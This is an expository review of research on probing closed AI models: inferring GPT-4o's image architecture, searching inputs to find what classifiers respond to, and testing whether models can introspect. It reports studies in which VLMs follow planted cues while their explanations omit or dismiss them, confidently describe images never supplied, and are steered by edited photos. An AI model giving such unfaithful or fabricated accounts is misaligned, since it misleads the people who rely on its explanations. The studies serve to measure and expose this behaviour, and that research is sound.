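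Yan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-ImgEval*, considered two possible designs. In next-scale prediction, also called VAR, the model first predicts a tiny, blurry version of the picture and then a series of corrections at larger sizes. The decoder enlarges all of these to the same size, adds them up and converts the total to pixels:

picture = D(Σ up(z_s)), summing over all scales s.

Here z_s is the layer of detail predicted at scale s, "up" is the enlargement, and D is the decoder. The other design is a hybrid in which a transformer predicts a sequence of visual tokens, which then guide a diffusion model.

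ChatGPT showed users a picture that gradually sharpened, which Yan and colleagues connect with next-scale prediction. The animation is poor evidence, because pictures also sharpen during diffusion and a designer can add the effect to any loading screen. The generation order The Verge described fits next-scale prediction badly, because that method produces the whole picture at every scale.

### The classifier's verdict

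To choose between the designs, Yan and colleagues generated 10,000 images with a VAR generator and 10,000 with a diffusion head, using the same prompts. They trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart, then ran it on GPT-4o images collected from ChatGPT's website. It "consistently" labelled these as diffusion. They call this strong evidence for a diffusion head, but they don't report what percentage of the images received that label or how accurate the classifier was on images of known origin.

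A bigger difficulty is that the classifier had only two answers. With equal numbers of training images, an ideal classifier computes

p(diffusion | x) = p(x | diffusion) / [p(x | diffusion) + p(x | VAR)],

where x is the image and each term on the right is the probability of such an image under one of the two generators. Suppose a GPT-4o image has a probability of one in a billion under the diffusion head and one in a trillion under the VAR generator. Neither is a good match, yet the classifier will report diffusion with 99.9% confidence. It would have to give one of the two labels to a photograph or a watercolour too.

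The classifier also learned from only one generator of each kind. Two generators can differ in training data, colour balance and sharpness as well as in their decoders, and a classifier will use whichever difference is easiest to detect. The result therefore supports only the claim that GPT-4o's images looked more like one generator's than the other's. To extend it to whole families of decoders, researchers would have to test the classifier on several other generators from each family and on families it had never seen, and let it answer "neither". DALL·E 3 would have been a good control, because OpenAI also made it and had confirmed that DALL·E used diffusion. OpenAI planned to shut it down on May 12, 2026, according to Neurohive's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, so a new study might have to rely on saved images.

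Upscaling could mislead even a good classifier. Yan and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o returned sharp pictures when they asked for blurry ones, and they suspect that a final stage enlarges the picture and adds detail. If that stage left its own fine texture on every image, the classifier might detect the upscaler instead of the decoder. A next-scale decoder followed by a diffusion upscaler could then be mistaken for a diffusion decoder. Running the 10,000 VAR images through several upscalers would test whether the label changes.

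The evidence for an upscaler is mixed. Yan and colleagues write that NPR, a detector of enlargement artefacts, recognised GPT-4o's images with 99% accuracy, but their results table gives 78.25%, in the middle of the seven detectors they tried. They also acknowledge that the tendency towards sharp pictures may come from training.

### A hint on a whiteboard

Yan and colleagues found another clue in OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), which opens with a generated photo of a woman writing on a glass whiteboard. Her diagram runs from tokens to a transformer to diffusion to pixels. The board also has a list of drawbacks of modelling text, pixels and sound with one big transformer, and a proposal to "compose autoregressive prior with a powerful decoder".

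The prompt printed on the page specifies these words, so whoever wrote the prompt chose the diagram, not GPT-4o. The diagram is therefore better evidence than a model's description of itself would be, and arguably better than the classifier's result. But the page never states that GPT-4o works this way, and the writer might have had a research idea or a joke in mind. Either way, the hint is a partial disclosure by the company, not an inference from the model's behaviour.

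### Continuous or discrete tokens?

Yan and colleagues also made a guess about the tokens. A discrete tokenizer replaces each vector z in a compressed picture with the nearest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook:

q = the k that minimises ‖z − c_k‖², where c_k is entry k.

A continuous tokenizer keeps the encoder's output, z, without quantizing it. Some researchers think GPT-4o probably used a continuous tokenizer because discrete ones, they say, are known for faithful reconstruction, and GPT-4o altered lighting, colours and faces even when told to return a picture unchanged.

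That argument looks backwards. In *VTBench*, Lin, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared many tokenizers by encoding and decoding pictures, and found that continuous ones generally reproduced the pictures more faithfully. Outsiders can't run a GPT-4o tokenizer separately, so the researchers asked GPT-4o to recreate each picture exactly. The table shows some of their results for film posters. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures accuracy pixel by pixel. At 20 decibels, the typical error is 10% of the brightness range, and at 40 it is 1%.

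| System | Tokenizer | PSNR (decibels) | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Continuous | 38.9 | 0.02% |
| Infinity-d64 | Discrete | 39.3 | 4.4% |
| Chameleon | Discrete | 27.2 | 57.8% |
| Janus Pro | Discrete | 25.3 | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 17.8 | 1.8% |

Chameleon and Janus Pro used smaller images, which makes lettering harder to preserve. Even so, poor copying doesn't rule out a discrete tokenizer.

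The copying test also can't establish that a model's tokenizer loses fine detail. GPT-4o had the least accurate pixels in this table but got almost all the letters right, which would be unexpected from such a tokenizer. It probably redrew each poster from what it had recognised. It also tended to crop pictures and change their proportions, and even a small shift ruins a pixel-by-pixel score. The test therefore measures the whole system rather than the tokenizer alone.

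Yan and colleagues also argue, citing earlier research, that discrete tokens can impair a model's understanding of images. This would matter only if GPT-4o used the same tokens to read and draw images, but a system can use separate encoders for the two tasks.

### Do the two studies disagree?

Lin and colleagues argue that GPT-4o was autoregressive rather than diffusion-based, which appears to contradict the classifier's result. In their main experiment, they blurred the text in pictures of scientific abstracts until people couldn't read it. When told to recreate the pictures without alteration, three diffusion-based image editors reproduced the blur, but GPT-4o produced clean, fluent paragraphs. When asked to transcribe the blurred originals, GPT-4o gave text that closely matched the paragraphs it had drawn. The researchers conclude that one autoregressive model both interprets the original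 picture and generates the new one.

The restored text and the classifier's result are compatible on this point. The hybrid design also has an autoregressive transformer that decides what the picture will contain, and the diffusion stage only renders that content. Restored text is evidence about the transformer, while the classifier looked for traces of the diffusion stage.

The experiment doesn't prove a single shared model, though. A VLM that reads the blurred page and sends the text to a separate diffusion generator could also produce matching paragraphs. Adding such a pipeline to the comparison would show how much the result depends on a shared network. Lin and colleagues also assume that the model invented the missing words, but one transcription describes an open-source language model with 2 billion parameters, which is a very specific detail to invent. If the original abstract was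 about such a model, GPT-4o must have read that detail from information left in the blurred pixels.

The two studies disagree about the decoder. Lin and colleagues consider next-scale prediction more likely than a diffusion decoder, while the classifier's results favor diffusion. They argue that next-scale prediction uses tokens that suit the way a language model takes in and produces data. This is an argument about good engineering, and they didn't test it on GPT-4o's images. The classifier provides some evidence, though it is weak, and the whiteboard supports the same conclusion. The hybrid therefore seems the better guess, but it shouldn't be treated as established.

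*BLIP3-o* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites the hypothesis about GPT-4o as a motivation for its own open model, which combines an autoregressive model with diffusion. The model scored 0.84 on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts, which is the same score Yan and colleagues had measured for GPT-4o. The equal scores don't show that GPT-4o was also a hybrid, since Janus-Pro, a purely autoregressive model, scored nearly as high, at 0.80.

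The word "hybrid" covers several different designs. In BLIP3-o, a transformer guides one diffusion process that produces CLIP features, and a second diffusion process turns those features into pixels. Yan and colleagues drew four candidate designs for GPT-4o, all with a diffusion head but with different visual encoders. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, described another guess, in which the autoregressive model makes a rough picture and the diffusion model starts from that picture instead of random noise.

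BLIP3-o may be a misleading training example for a better classifier, even though its design is public. Its developers fine-tuned it on about 60,000 examples that they made by prompting GPT-4o. Its pictures may resemble GPT-4o's for that reason alone, which could lead a classifier to wrongly indicate that the two models share a design.

### What OpenAI has disclosed since

In *An Empirical Study of GPT-4o Image Generation Capabilities*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with other generators on more than 20 tasks but drew no conclusion about its architecture, because they found no definitive evidence. Lin and colleagues still describe the design as undisclosed in the 2026 revision of their study. OpenAI has confirmed that the generator was autoregressive, but researchers can still only infer what the decoder is.

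Findings about GPT-4o may not apply to its successors. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, and its research lead, Boyuan Chen, said the company had "revamped" the architecture "from scratch". Neurohive reports that he wouldn't say whether the new model used diffusion or autoregression.

The newer systems also have more stages that could leave traces in a picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that can reason, search the web and develop a simple prompt before producing an image. Those steps can change what a picture contains without changing how the decoder draws it. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026, and *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* states that the company puts invisible watermarks in its images. A watermark is a pixel pattern unrelated to the decoder's design, but a classifier trained on other companies' images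 could mistake it for a sign of one decoder or the other.

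## Can a search over inputs find the features a model responds to?

Outsiders have had little success working out how closed models are built. Finding out what a model responds to is easier, because a computer can try thousands of inputs and keep the ones that work best.

### Climbing with and without gradients

Researchers who have a network's weights can use activation maximization to look for the picture that gives the highest activation in one of its units, where a unit is a single number the network computes. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) describes the basic procedure. A computer starts with a random picture and uses the weights to calculate the gradient, which is the rate at which the unit's activation would change as each pixel changes. It then adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the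 activation, and repeats the process.

Left unconstrained, the search tends to end in a "fooling" image, which excites the unit but looks nothing like the objects the unit learned to detect. Nguyen and colleagues therefore searched over the inputs to an image generator, G, instead of over pixels:

ŷ = the y that maximises Φ(G(y)) − λ‖y‖.

Here y is the generator's input code, Φ is the unit's activation, and the last term penalizes extreme codes. The search can now return only pictures that the generator can produce.

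They argue that synthetic pictures can be more informative than photos. If a unit responds to a photo of a lawn mower on grass, the grass may be irrelevant. But if a picture generated to excite the unit also contains grass, the unit has probably learned to respond to grass. This inference is weaker if the generator tends to put grass under lawn mowers regardless of the unit.

Neuroscientists have no gradients either, since nobody knows all the connections in a brain. Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli*, describe a method first used on neurons in monkeys' visual cortex. A genetic algorithm proposes 20 codes, a generator turns them into pictures, and the neuron's response to each picture is its score. The algorithm then breeds 20 new codes from the high-scoring ones. In a test on an open network, 500 generations produced a picture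 that raised one unit's activation to 72.4, compared with 40.6 for the best of 1.4 million photos.

This method needs only a score for each picture. For a closed classifier, the score can be one of the probabilities it returns.

### UNBOX step by step

Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, search over written descriptions. Their target is an image classifier that returns a probability for each of its classes, and the searcher doesn't need to know what the classes are called. For a chosen class j, the search works like this:

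1. Start with the prompt "a picture of a random object".
2. An image generator, FLUX.1-schnell, draws the prompt p.
3. The classifier returns s, the probability that the picture belongs to class j.
4. A program compares s with a moving average of earlier scores, and with a threshold of 0.01. It converts the results into a stock piece of advice, such as to make small adjustments or to try a very different subject.
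5. A language model reads the advice and suggests an edit. A second call to the same language model applies the edit, keeping the prompt to 20 words, and the process returns to step 2.

Suppose the average score so far is 0.002 and a picture of a beach scores 0.006. This is an upward trend of 0.004, so the advice is to keep going in that direction.

Whenever a picture scores at least 0.01, the program splits the picture's prompt into words, uses the generator to make a picture from each word alone, and scores those pictures too. The five highest-scoring words become the description of the class. The search stops when the classifier assigns ten pictures in a row to class j, or after 1,000 steps. Each step takes 15 seconds on two high-end processors, so one class can take just over four hours.

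Carnemolla and colleagues tested UNBOX on ResNet50 and ViT-B/16, two open classifiers that they treated as closed. Neither is a VLM. For 30 classes, they checked how well the five words matched each class's name and photos. They compared UNBOX with three methods that use a network's internals.

| Method | What it needs | Names, ResNet50 | Names, ViT | Photos, ResNet50 | Photos, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
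| CLIP-Dissect | Weights and images | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| WWW | Weights and images | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| DEXTER | Weights | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| UNBOX | Probabilities | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Random words | Nothing | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

UNBOX did remarkably well for a method with so little access, but the claim that it "matches or surpasses" white-box tools holds for only some of these columns. WWW did better on photos for both classifiers, by 0.20 on ViT. UNBOX led WWW by 0.04 on names for ResNet50, but UNBOX's score had a standard deviation of 0.09 over three runs. The comparison also somewhat favours UNBOX, because CLIP-Dissect and WWW describe individual neurons, so Carnemolla and colleagues had to assemble each class's description from four neurons and the final output.

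### Whose association is it?

The search also found suspicious cues. ResNet50's "snorkel" class often responded to water, waves or sea animals, and ViT's "space bar" class responded to scenes of typing whether or not the key was visible.

Some of these associations could come from the generator. If FLUX adds a diver when the prompt is "ocean", then "ocean" will score well even though the classifier responded to the diver's snorkel. Carnemolla and colleagues looked at heat maps of the regions that influenced the classifier, which helps, but making them requires access to the network's internals. An outsider could instead erase the diver from the picture and score it again.

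UNBOX also suggests that when its words match a class name poorly, the classifier may be biased. That is possible, but it makes the scores hard to interpret, because both good and poor matches can then be taken as evidence that the method works.

A test with a known bias is more convincing. In the Waterbirds set of composite pictures, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so classifiers learn to rely on the background. The search started from "a picture of a bird" and used a VLM to describe the high-scoring pictures. It produced "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds. Carnemolla and colleagues used the descriptions to regroup the training pictures and retrain the classifier. Its accuracy on the hardest group was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 89.9% with the true group labels, so the descriptions evidently matched the real bias.

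UNBOX struggles when a class depends on features that are hard to put into words. It failed on howler monkeys, which ImageNet photos often show against dense foliage with subtle textures.

### If the service returns no probabilities

The search depends on very small changes in probability. Early scores can be below 0.001, and the program treats a difference of more than 0.0001 as progress. If a service returned only its chosen label, a researcher would need about 100,000 independent answers per picture to estimate a probability of 0.001 with a standard error of 0.0001. UNBOX in its present form therefore can't be used on most leading VLMs, which don't return probabilities. It might work on the GPT-6 models that still return log-probabilities when reasoning is switched off, for example by using the probability of the answer "yes" to a fixed question as the score.

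Another option is to have the model choose between pictures. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) does this with photos of products, houses, hotels and job candidates. In its best-performing method, Google's Gemini 3 Flash compares two edited versions of a photo in both orders, and the program discards inconsistent votes. A language model then rewrites the editing instructions for the losing version, an image editor makes new versions to compare with the winner, and the process repeats until the votes are nearly even.

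They then tested the edited photos on nine VLMs, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A single edit meant to make a photo more appealing raised its chance of selection by roughly 0.2 to 0.4, and the better search methods often added another 0.1 to 0.3. Successful edits gave houses twilight skies and lush gardens, and put job candidates in business clothes. Applying these themes directly to the original photos worked about as well as the full search when the photos showed people, but worse than the single edit when they showed products.

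Three search methods found similar themes, which Cherep and colleagues take as a sign of stable preferences. But all three used the same judge and the same editor, so they would all miss a feature that only Claude favours or one that the editor never proposes. People also preferred the final versions, choosing them 62% to 68% of the time and the originals about 30%.

### The hidden vocabulary of DALL-E 2

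The best-known claim of a strange trigger in a closed model came from a much less systematic search. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, drew text badly. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) prompted it with "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles" and used the gibberish in the resulting picture as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced images of vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced images of birds. Text from a picture of two whales discussing food, roughly "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea", produced images of seafood.

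They concluded that DALL-E 2 seemed to have a vocabulary of its own. As further evidence, they wrote a prompt with "eating" between the bird phrase and "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which they read as "bugs". Some of the resulting pictures showed birds eating bugs.

The paper reports many exceptions. The bug phrase produced bugs only about half the time, and the bird phrase sometimes produced flying insects when the prompt specified a different style. Much of the gibberish produced unrelated pictures, and finding robust examples took a lot of experimentation.

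Other researchers soon challenged the claim. According to Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don't Understand*, Benjamin Hilton found that adding "3D render" to the bug phrase produced images of sea creatures and rocks. Hilton's best guess was that the results were due to chance, or perhaps that the bird phrase looked like a species' Latin name. In a Twitter thread, Joscha Bach (2022) agreed that the bird phrase produced birds but called its connection to the drawn text spurious, because DALL-E 2 drew different strings every time. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* reported that gibberish words didn't reliably combine.

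### Word fragments

Millière (2022) offered a more specific explanation in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*. DALL-E 2's text encoder splits unfamiliar words into fragments that it has seen in other words. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" shares its opening fragments with Apodidae and Ploceidae, the scientific names of two bird families. An encoder that has learned to connect those fragments with birds might treat the phrase as bird-like.

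Millière tested some of this explanation's predictions. The word "uccoisegeljaros", made from pieces of the German, Italian, French and Spanish words for "birds", also produced birds. The invented Latin name "scariosus ferocianensis" produced scorpions and similar creatures, which fits Hilton's guess. Exact fragments can't fully explain the results, though, because words cut at other points worked too. One of them, "voiscellpajaraux", produced birds in DALL-E 2 but houses in DALL-E mini, a different generator that may split words differently. Millière showed sample pictures but didn't measure how often each word worked.

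In *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Fraser (2026) ran a larger test on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The test compared 200 nonsense words built from suggestive pieces, such as "cr-" and "-oid", with 100 random pronounceable ones. The model generated 16 pictures for each word. A word's consistency was the share of its pictures whose closest match, among all 5,664 in the experiment, came from the same word. Consistency averaged 0.37 for the suggestive words and 0.21 for the random ones.

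Ordinary word fragments would explain the difference at least as well as sound symbolism, which is Fraser's explanation. Fraser disqualified "crashor" and "groomus" because they contain "crash" and "groom", but counted "crashax" and "broomix" among three genuinely invented words even though they contain "crash" and "broom".

The random words also show how easily a search can turn up a false "vocabulary". Two of the 100 had perfect scores, and both have real referents. "Gopis" are milkmaids in Hindu tradition, and "coxen" is part of a parrot's name. At that rate, someone who tried 50 random strings would have a 64% chance of finding at least one that gave perfectly consistent pictures.

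Fragments of made-up words may matter less in newer systems. Some generators use large language models to process prompts, and *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) reports that such models show little of people's sensitivity to these fragments. If a service rewrites a prompt before generating an image, a nonsense word may also never reach the generator.

### What a real vocabulary would predict

If "Apoploe vesrreaitais" were DALL-E 2's word for birds, it should keep that meaning in new sentences and styles. It should also appear more often in drawn text about birds than about trains. Reversing the sentence about birds and bugs should produce images of bugs eating birds. Hilton's and Bach's observations count against the first two predictions.

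The claim also has to rule out some results in advance. Daras and Dimakis found their bird phrase in a picture of farmers discussing vegetables, and suggested that the farmers might be talking about birds that interfered with their crops. If explanations like this can be added afterward, almost any result would fit the claim.

A fairer test would collect the text a model draws in its pictures for 50 topics and use each string as a prompt. People who don't know which topic each string came from would then match the new pictures to the list of topics. Random guesses would be right about 2% of the time. Repeating the test with each string's fragments shuffled would show whether the original "words" carry any meaning beyond their parts.

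### Inputs that suffice

A successful search shows that a particular input is enough to produce a particular output, but not that the input's features are necessary. Pictures of water may be enough to make the classifier output "snorkel", but finding out whether water is necessary requires testing it on a picture of a snorkel without water, such as one on a shop shelf.

Searches from different starting points can also produce different pictures. In *XDream*, a later account of the genetic-algorithm method, ten random starts gave similar activations but different pictures. In the network's later layers, a picture halfway between two of these results activated the unit less than either result did. The unit may therefore respond to several separate kinds of picture, and a single search would find only one. Sampling from a distribution instead of searching for a maximum would find more of them,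 but only those the generator can produce.

Even with full access to the weights, a search may find a picture that doesn't explain how the network handles ordinary photos. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed how to build a unit that responds to feathers in photos, even though activation maximization produces a doughnut for it. They added a small circuit that detects synthetic pictures and switches the unit's behaviour. Applying such circuits to a whole layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also found that unmodified networks process these synthetic pictures very differently from photos.

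UNBOX's pictures look more natural than those, but they are still synthetic. An outsider can check UNBOX's words by collecting real photos with and without each feature and comparing the classifier's probabilities. Repeating the search with a second generator would help separate the classifier's associations from FLUX's.

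## Can a model be asked about its own representations?

A researcher who wants to know whether a VLM relied on the water in a photo of a snorkel could ask the model. The researcher can take the answer as a report, which needs to be true to be useful, or treat it as behaviour and look for patterns across many answers, whether or not they are true. Reports are easy to get and often convincing, as were the reasoning models' explanations of why a cow and a Coke can survived an image-text loop, but that doesn't make them true.

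### Knowing more than an observer

You know whether you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your behaviour. Philosophers call this privileged access. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea to language models in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. A model has privileged access to a fact if its internal states encode the fact and the model can use it, but someone who sees only the model's inputs and outputs can't reliably work it out. Without such access, a closed model's report contains only what an outsider could infer from the text.

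A language model can write a sentence and then correctly report whether its sampling temperature was high or low, but this doesn't show that it has special access to the setting. When prompted for a "crazy" sentence, the model reports a high temperature whatever the setting, and when prompted for a "factual" one, it reports a low temperature. Another model given the same text guesses the temperature just as well. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues therefore count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation.

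*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed results from tests of this kind. In one experiment, Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it predicted better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. In another experiment, models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and their judgments matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Even the model in the first experiment could have succeeded by running through the hypothetical situation and reporting what it would do, without inspecting anything inside itself.

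### The reality check

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that introspection requires second-order computation as well as privileged access. The model's report must come from a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". A model that labels a film review as positive uses its activations, but people don't usually call that introspection. They then re-examine experiments that seemed to show introspection.

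Ji-An and colleagues gave a language model sentences about good and bad behaviour, each with a label of 0 or 1 computed from the model's own activations, and had it predict the label of a new sentence. The model could succeed just by noticing that the 1s go with good behaviour. Singh and colleagues removed this clue by shuffling the moral labels before training the probe that produces the 0s and 1s. The probe still measured a definite direction in the activations, but the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the more common label.

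Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had models predict how strongly they would hold to a known fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the input embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and these predicted the outcome as well as the models did or better. The classifiers were given more examples than the models, but their success still shows that the outcome can be predicted from the input alone, so the models' accuracy doesn't establish that they can report on their own representations.

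Anthropic's concept-injection experiments are harder to dismiss. Researchers add a vector for a concept, such as "dog", to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. The most capable Claude models detected and named about 20% of the concepts, with almost no false alarms. Nothing in the text reveals the injection, so passing the test requires privileged access. But an injection puts the model in an unusual state, and a general mechanism for detecting unusual states would produce the same detections.

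To separate these explanations, Singh and colleagues added "gaslight" trials, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not change its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced the Claude pattern, often reported an injected thought here too. This mistake is understandable, since the only other option was that nothing had happened. But when the researchers added "textual manipulation" as a third option, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that there had been no intervention. Gemma 3 27B also failed.

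The criticism removes a reason to believe that models introspect, but it doesn't show that they don't. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models. They also concede that a genuine monitor of a model's internal states might detect the content of a thought without detecting its origin.

### New tests

Later experiments have mostly strengthened the criticism. Aoki and colleagues revisited Ji-An and colleagues' further claim that models can control their activations. They had four open models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and gave them only a score computed from their activations. Because the text was fixed, a model could raise its score only by changing its internal state, and the effects were small and inconsistent. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to answer "yes" to everything, including whether humans can breathe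 underwater, and that this bias fully explained its apparent ability to detect thoughts.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the open model OLMo 3 32B could identify which of nine sentences the experimenters had disturbed with an injection, a task in which a habit of answering "yes" doesn't help. After training, the model was right 89.6% of the time, where chance is 11.1%. But a linear probe on its activations had reached 98.3% early in training, when the model itself was still guessing, and a probe reached 37.2% even on a network with random weights. Injections evidently leave a trace that is easy to find, so a model could report one without any wider access to its representations.

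The best evidence that reports can be accurate comes from Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained Qwen3 32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters with random hidden preferences, such as how much Gregor Samsa minds a noisy washing machine. They never trained it to state the preferences. At an early checkpoint, the model's choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but the preferences it stated correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

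Atkinson and colleagues then trained 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter, and measured which of the newly trained components mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The two sets overlapped much more in accurate reporters (a similarity of 0.34) than in inaccurate ones (0.08), so a report can draw on the same information that drives behaviour. Outsiders can't run this check because it requires the weights, and they can't tell the two kinds of model apart by their choices, which are equally convincing.

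### Seen or injected?

VLMs can also confuse what is in the picture with what is only in their activations. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into six open VLMs, then asked each model what it saw, whether it had an injected thought and what the thought was. In 35% of trials with a plain grey picture, Gemma 3 27B named the concept as a thought and not as something it saw. It reported an injection in only 3 of 972 trials without one.

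Under the same injection, Gemma named the concept only 3% of the time when asked for the first word that came to mind. This partly answers Singh and colleagues, because a general alarm wouldn't identify the concept. None of the other models showed this advantage, although one couldn't follow the comparison prompt.

Gemma's success rate also fell from 35% to 3% when the picture showed an unrelated object, and to zero when the prompt asked about the injection before asking about the picture. When the researchers injected a visual version of the concept at the positions that carry the image, Gemma reported seeing the absent object in up to 62% of trials and never identified it as an injected thought. A VLM that outputs "I see a dog" can therefore be reporting its activations accurately even when the picture contains no dog.

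### What explanations leave out

Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's activations, but they can test its explanations by adding a cue that changes its answer and checking whether the explanation mentions the cue. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, asked VLMs which of two boxed objects was closer to the camera. They added cues such as a written hint, a hint inside the picture or a thicker box around one object.

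Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, including Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, were far more likely to mention the cues that had affected their answers than other models, which almost never did. But even these models mentioned image cues less often than text cues, and they hardly ever mentioned box thickness or left-right position. On the Waterbirds pictures, every model cited the background at a significant rate. When judging whether celebrities were blond, none cited gender, though it affected their answers. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention the cues that seem reasonable to use. The figures for o4-mini may be too low, because OpenAI showed only a summary of its reasoning.

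A model can mention a cue in its explanation and still follow it. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, took 50 drawings of coloured polygons about which Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly. When they marked a wrong answer in the picture, the model followed the mark 44 times, and 40 of those explanations didn't mention it. When they also recommended the wrong answer in text, the model followed the cues 49 times, and only six of those explanations mentioned neither cue. The model therefore disclosed cues more often even though it gave more wrong answers. Of the 49 explanations, 35 mentioned only the text, so counting any mention as disclosure would hide their omission of the visual cue. The model may also have failed to recognise the marks as a recommendation, in which case it had nothing to disclose.

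They ran smaller tests on three closed models with both cues present. The table shows how often each model followed the cues. The number in brackets is how many explanations mentioned neither cue.

| Model | Polygons | Recoloured photos | Art style and visual similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 12 of 34 (6) | 0 of 48 | 19 of 22 (19) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15 of 36 (2) | 2 of 49 (0) | 19 of 21 (4) |
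| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20 of 42 (0) | Not reported | Not reported |

These numbers are too small to rank the models, but they show that a model can mention the cues much more often in some tasks than in others. GPT-6 Luna never mentioned them when judging art style or visual similarity, but did so half the time in the polygon task.

Models can also be wrong about how they respond to cues that have no obvious connection with the task. Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Heart Means Recursion*, attached pictures of coloured shapes to a programming problem. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 never solved it with recursion (a function calling itself) when there was no picture, but always did when the picture was a red heart. When asked directly whether each shape meant "recursion" or "iteration", the models gave answers that correlated only weakly with the shapes' effects (0.22 to 0.31).

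Tartaglini and colleagues also report that when a shape influenced Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71.5% of its reasoning traces dismissed the shape as irrelevant. This probably overstates the problem, because they counted a shape as influential if it changed the rate of recursion by at least 10 percentage points, or two answers out of 20. Gemini used recursion 40% of the time without a picture, and at that rate the number of recursive answers in a set of 20 would differ from the expected eight by two or more almost half the time by chance. Some of the dismissed shapes may therefore have had no effect. GPT-5.4's result is stronger evidence that traces are unreliable, because its traces credited the shape less often when it had an effect (50.4%) than when it had none (74.7%).

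### Describing pictures that aren't there

A model can describe an image in detail without having received one. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models questions about images without attaching any. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details such as licence plates and brain nodules over 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind common in benchmark testing, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The descriptions looked no different from descriptions of real images.

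The models' answers were also often right. Across six benchmarks, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without the images. A small text-only model, trained on chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed, beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. An explanation that cites a shadow on the left lung may therefore come from the wording of the question.

Training can make models less likely to answer when an image is missing or wrong. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that training cut the rate of such answers from 45–88% to 3–18% across ten base models, though the trained models sometimes refused to answer about valid images.

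Researchers can test a closed model for the behaviour by comparing its answers with and without the image, which is how *Mirage Probes* (2026) defines it. An unchanged answer may mean the model isn't using the image, but doesn't prove it, because the image and the model's memorised associations often lead to the same answer unless the picture is counterfactual, like the blue banana.

### Answers as data

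Self-reports can be useful even when they are unreliable. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, let a language model answer a question x with an answer a, then ask about 50 fixed yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" and "Are your responses free from bias?" For each follow-up question qⱼ, they record

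zⱼ = P("yes" | x, a, qⱼ).

These probabilities, together with a few others such as the model's confidence before it answers, form a feature vector z. Using examples where they know whether the model answered correctly, they fit a linear classifier that estimates the probability of a correct answer as σ(w·z + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model claims to be correct with probability 0.95 when it is right and 0.90 when it is wrong. Its claims are badly overconfident, but the small difference in probability is still informative. If the model claims to be unbiased more often when it is wrong, the classifier gives the question about bias a negative weight.

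Sam and colleagues scored the predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. GPT-4o-mini's own confidence after answering scored 0.55 on school maths problems and 0.52 on programming problems, while the full vector scored 0.73 and 0.79.

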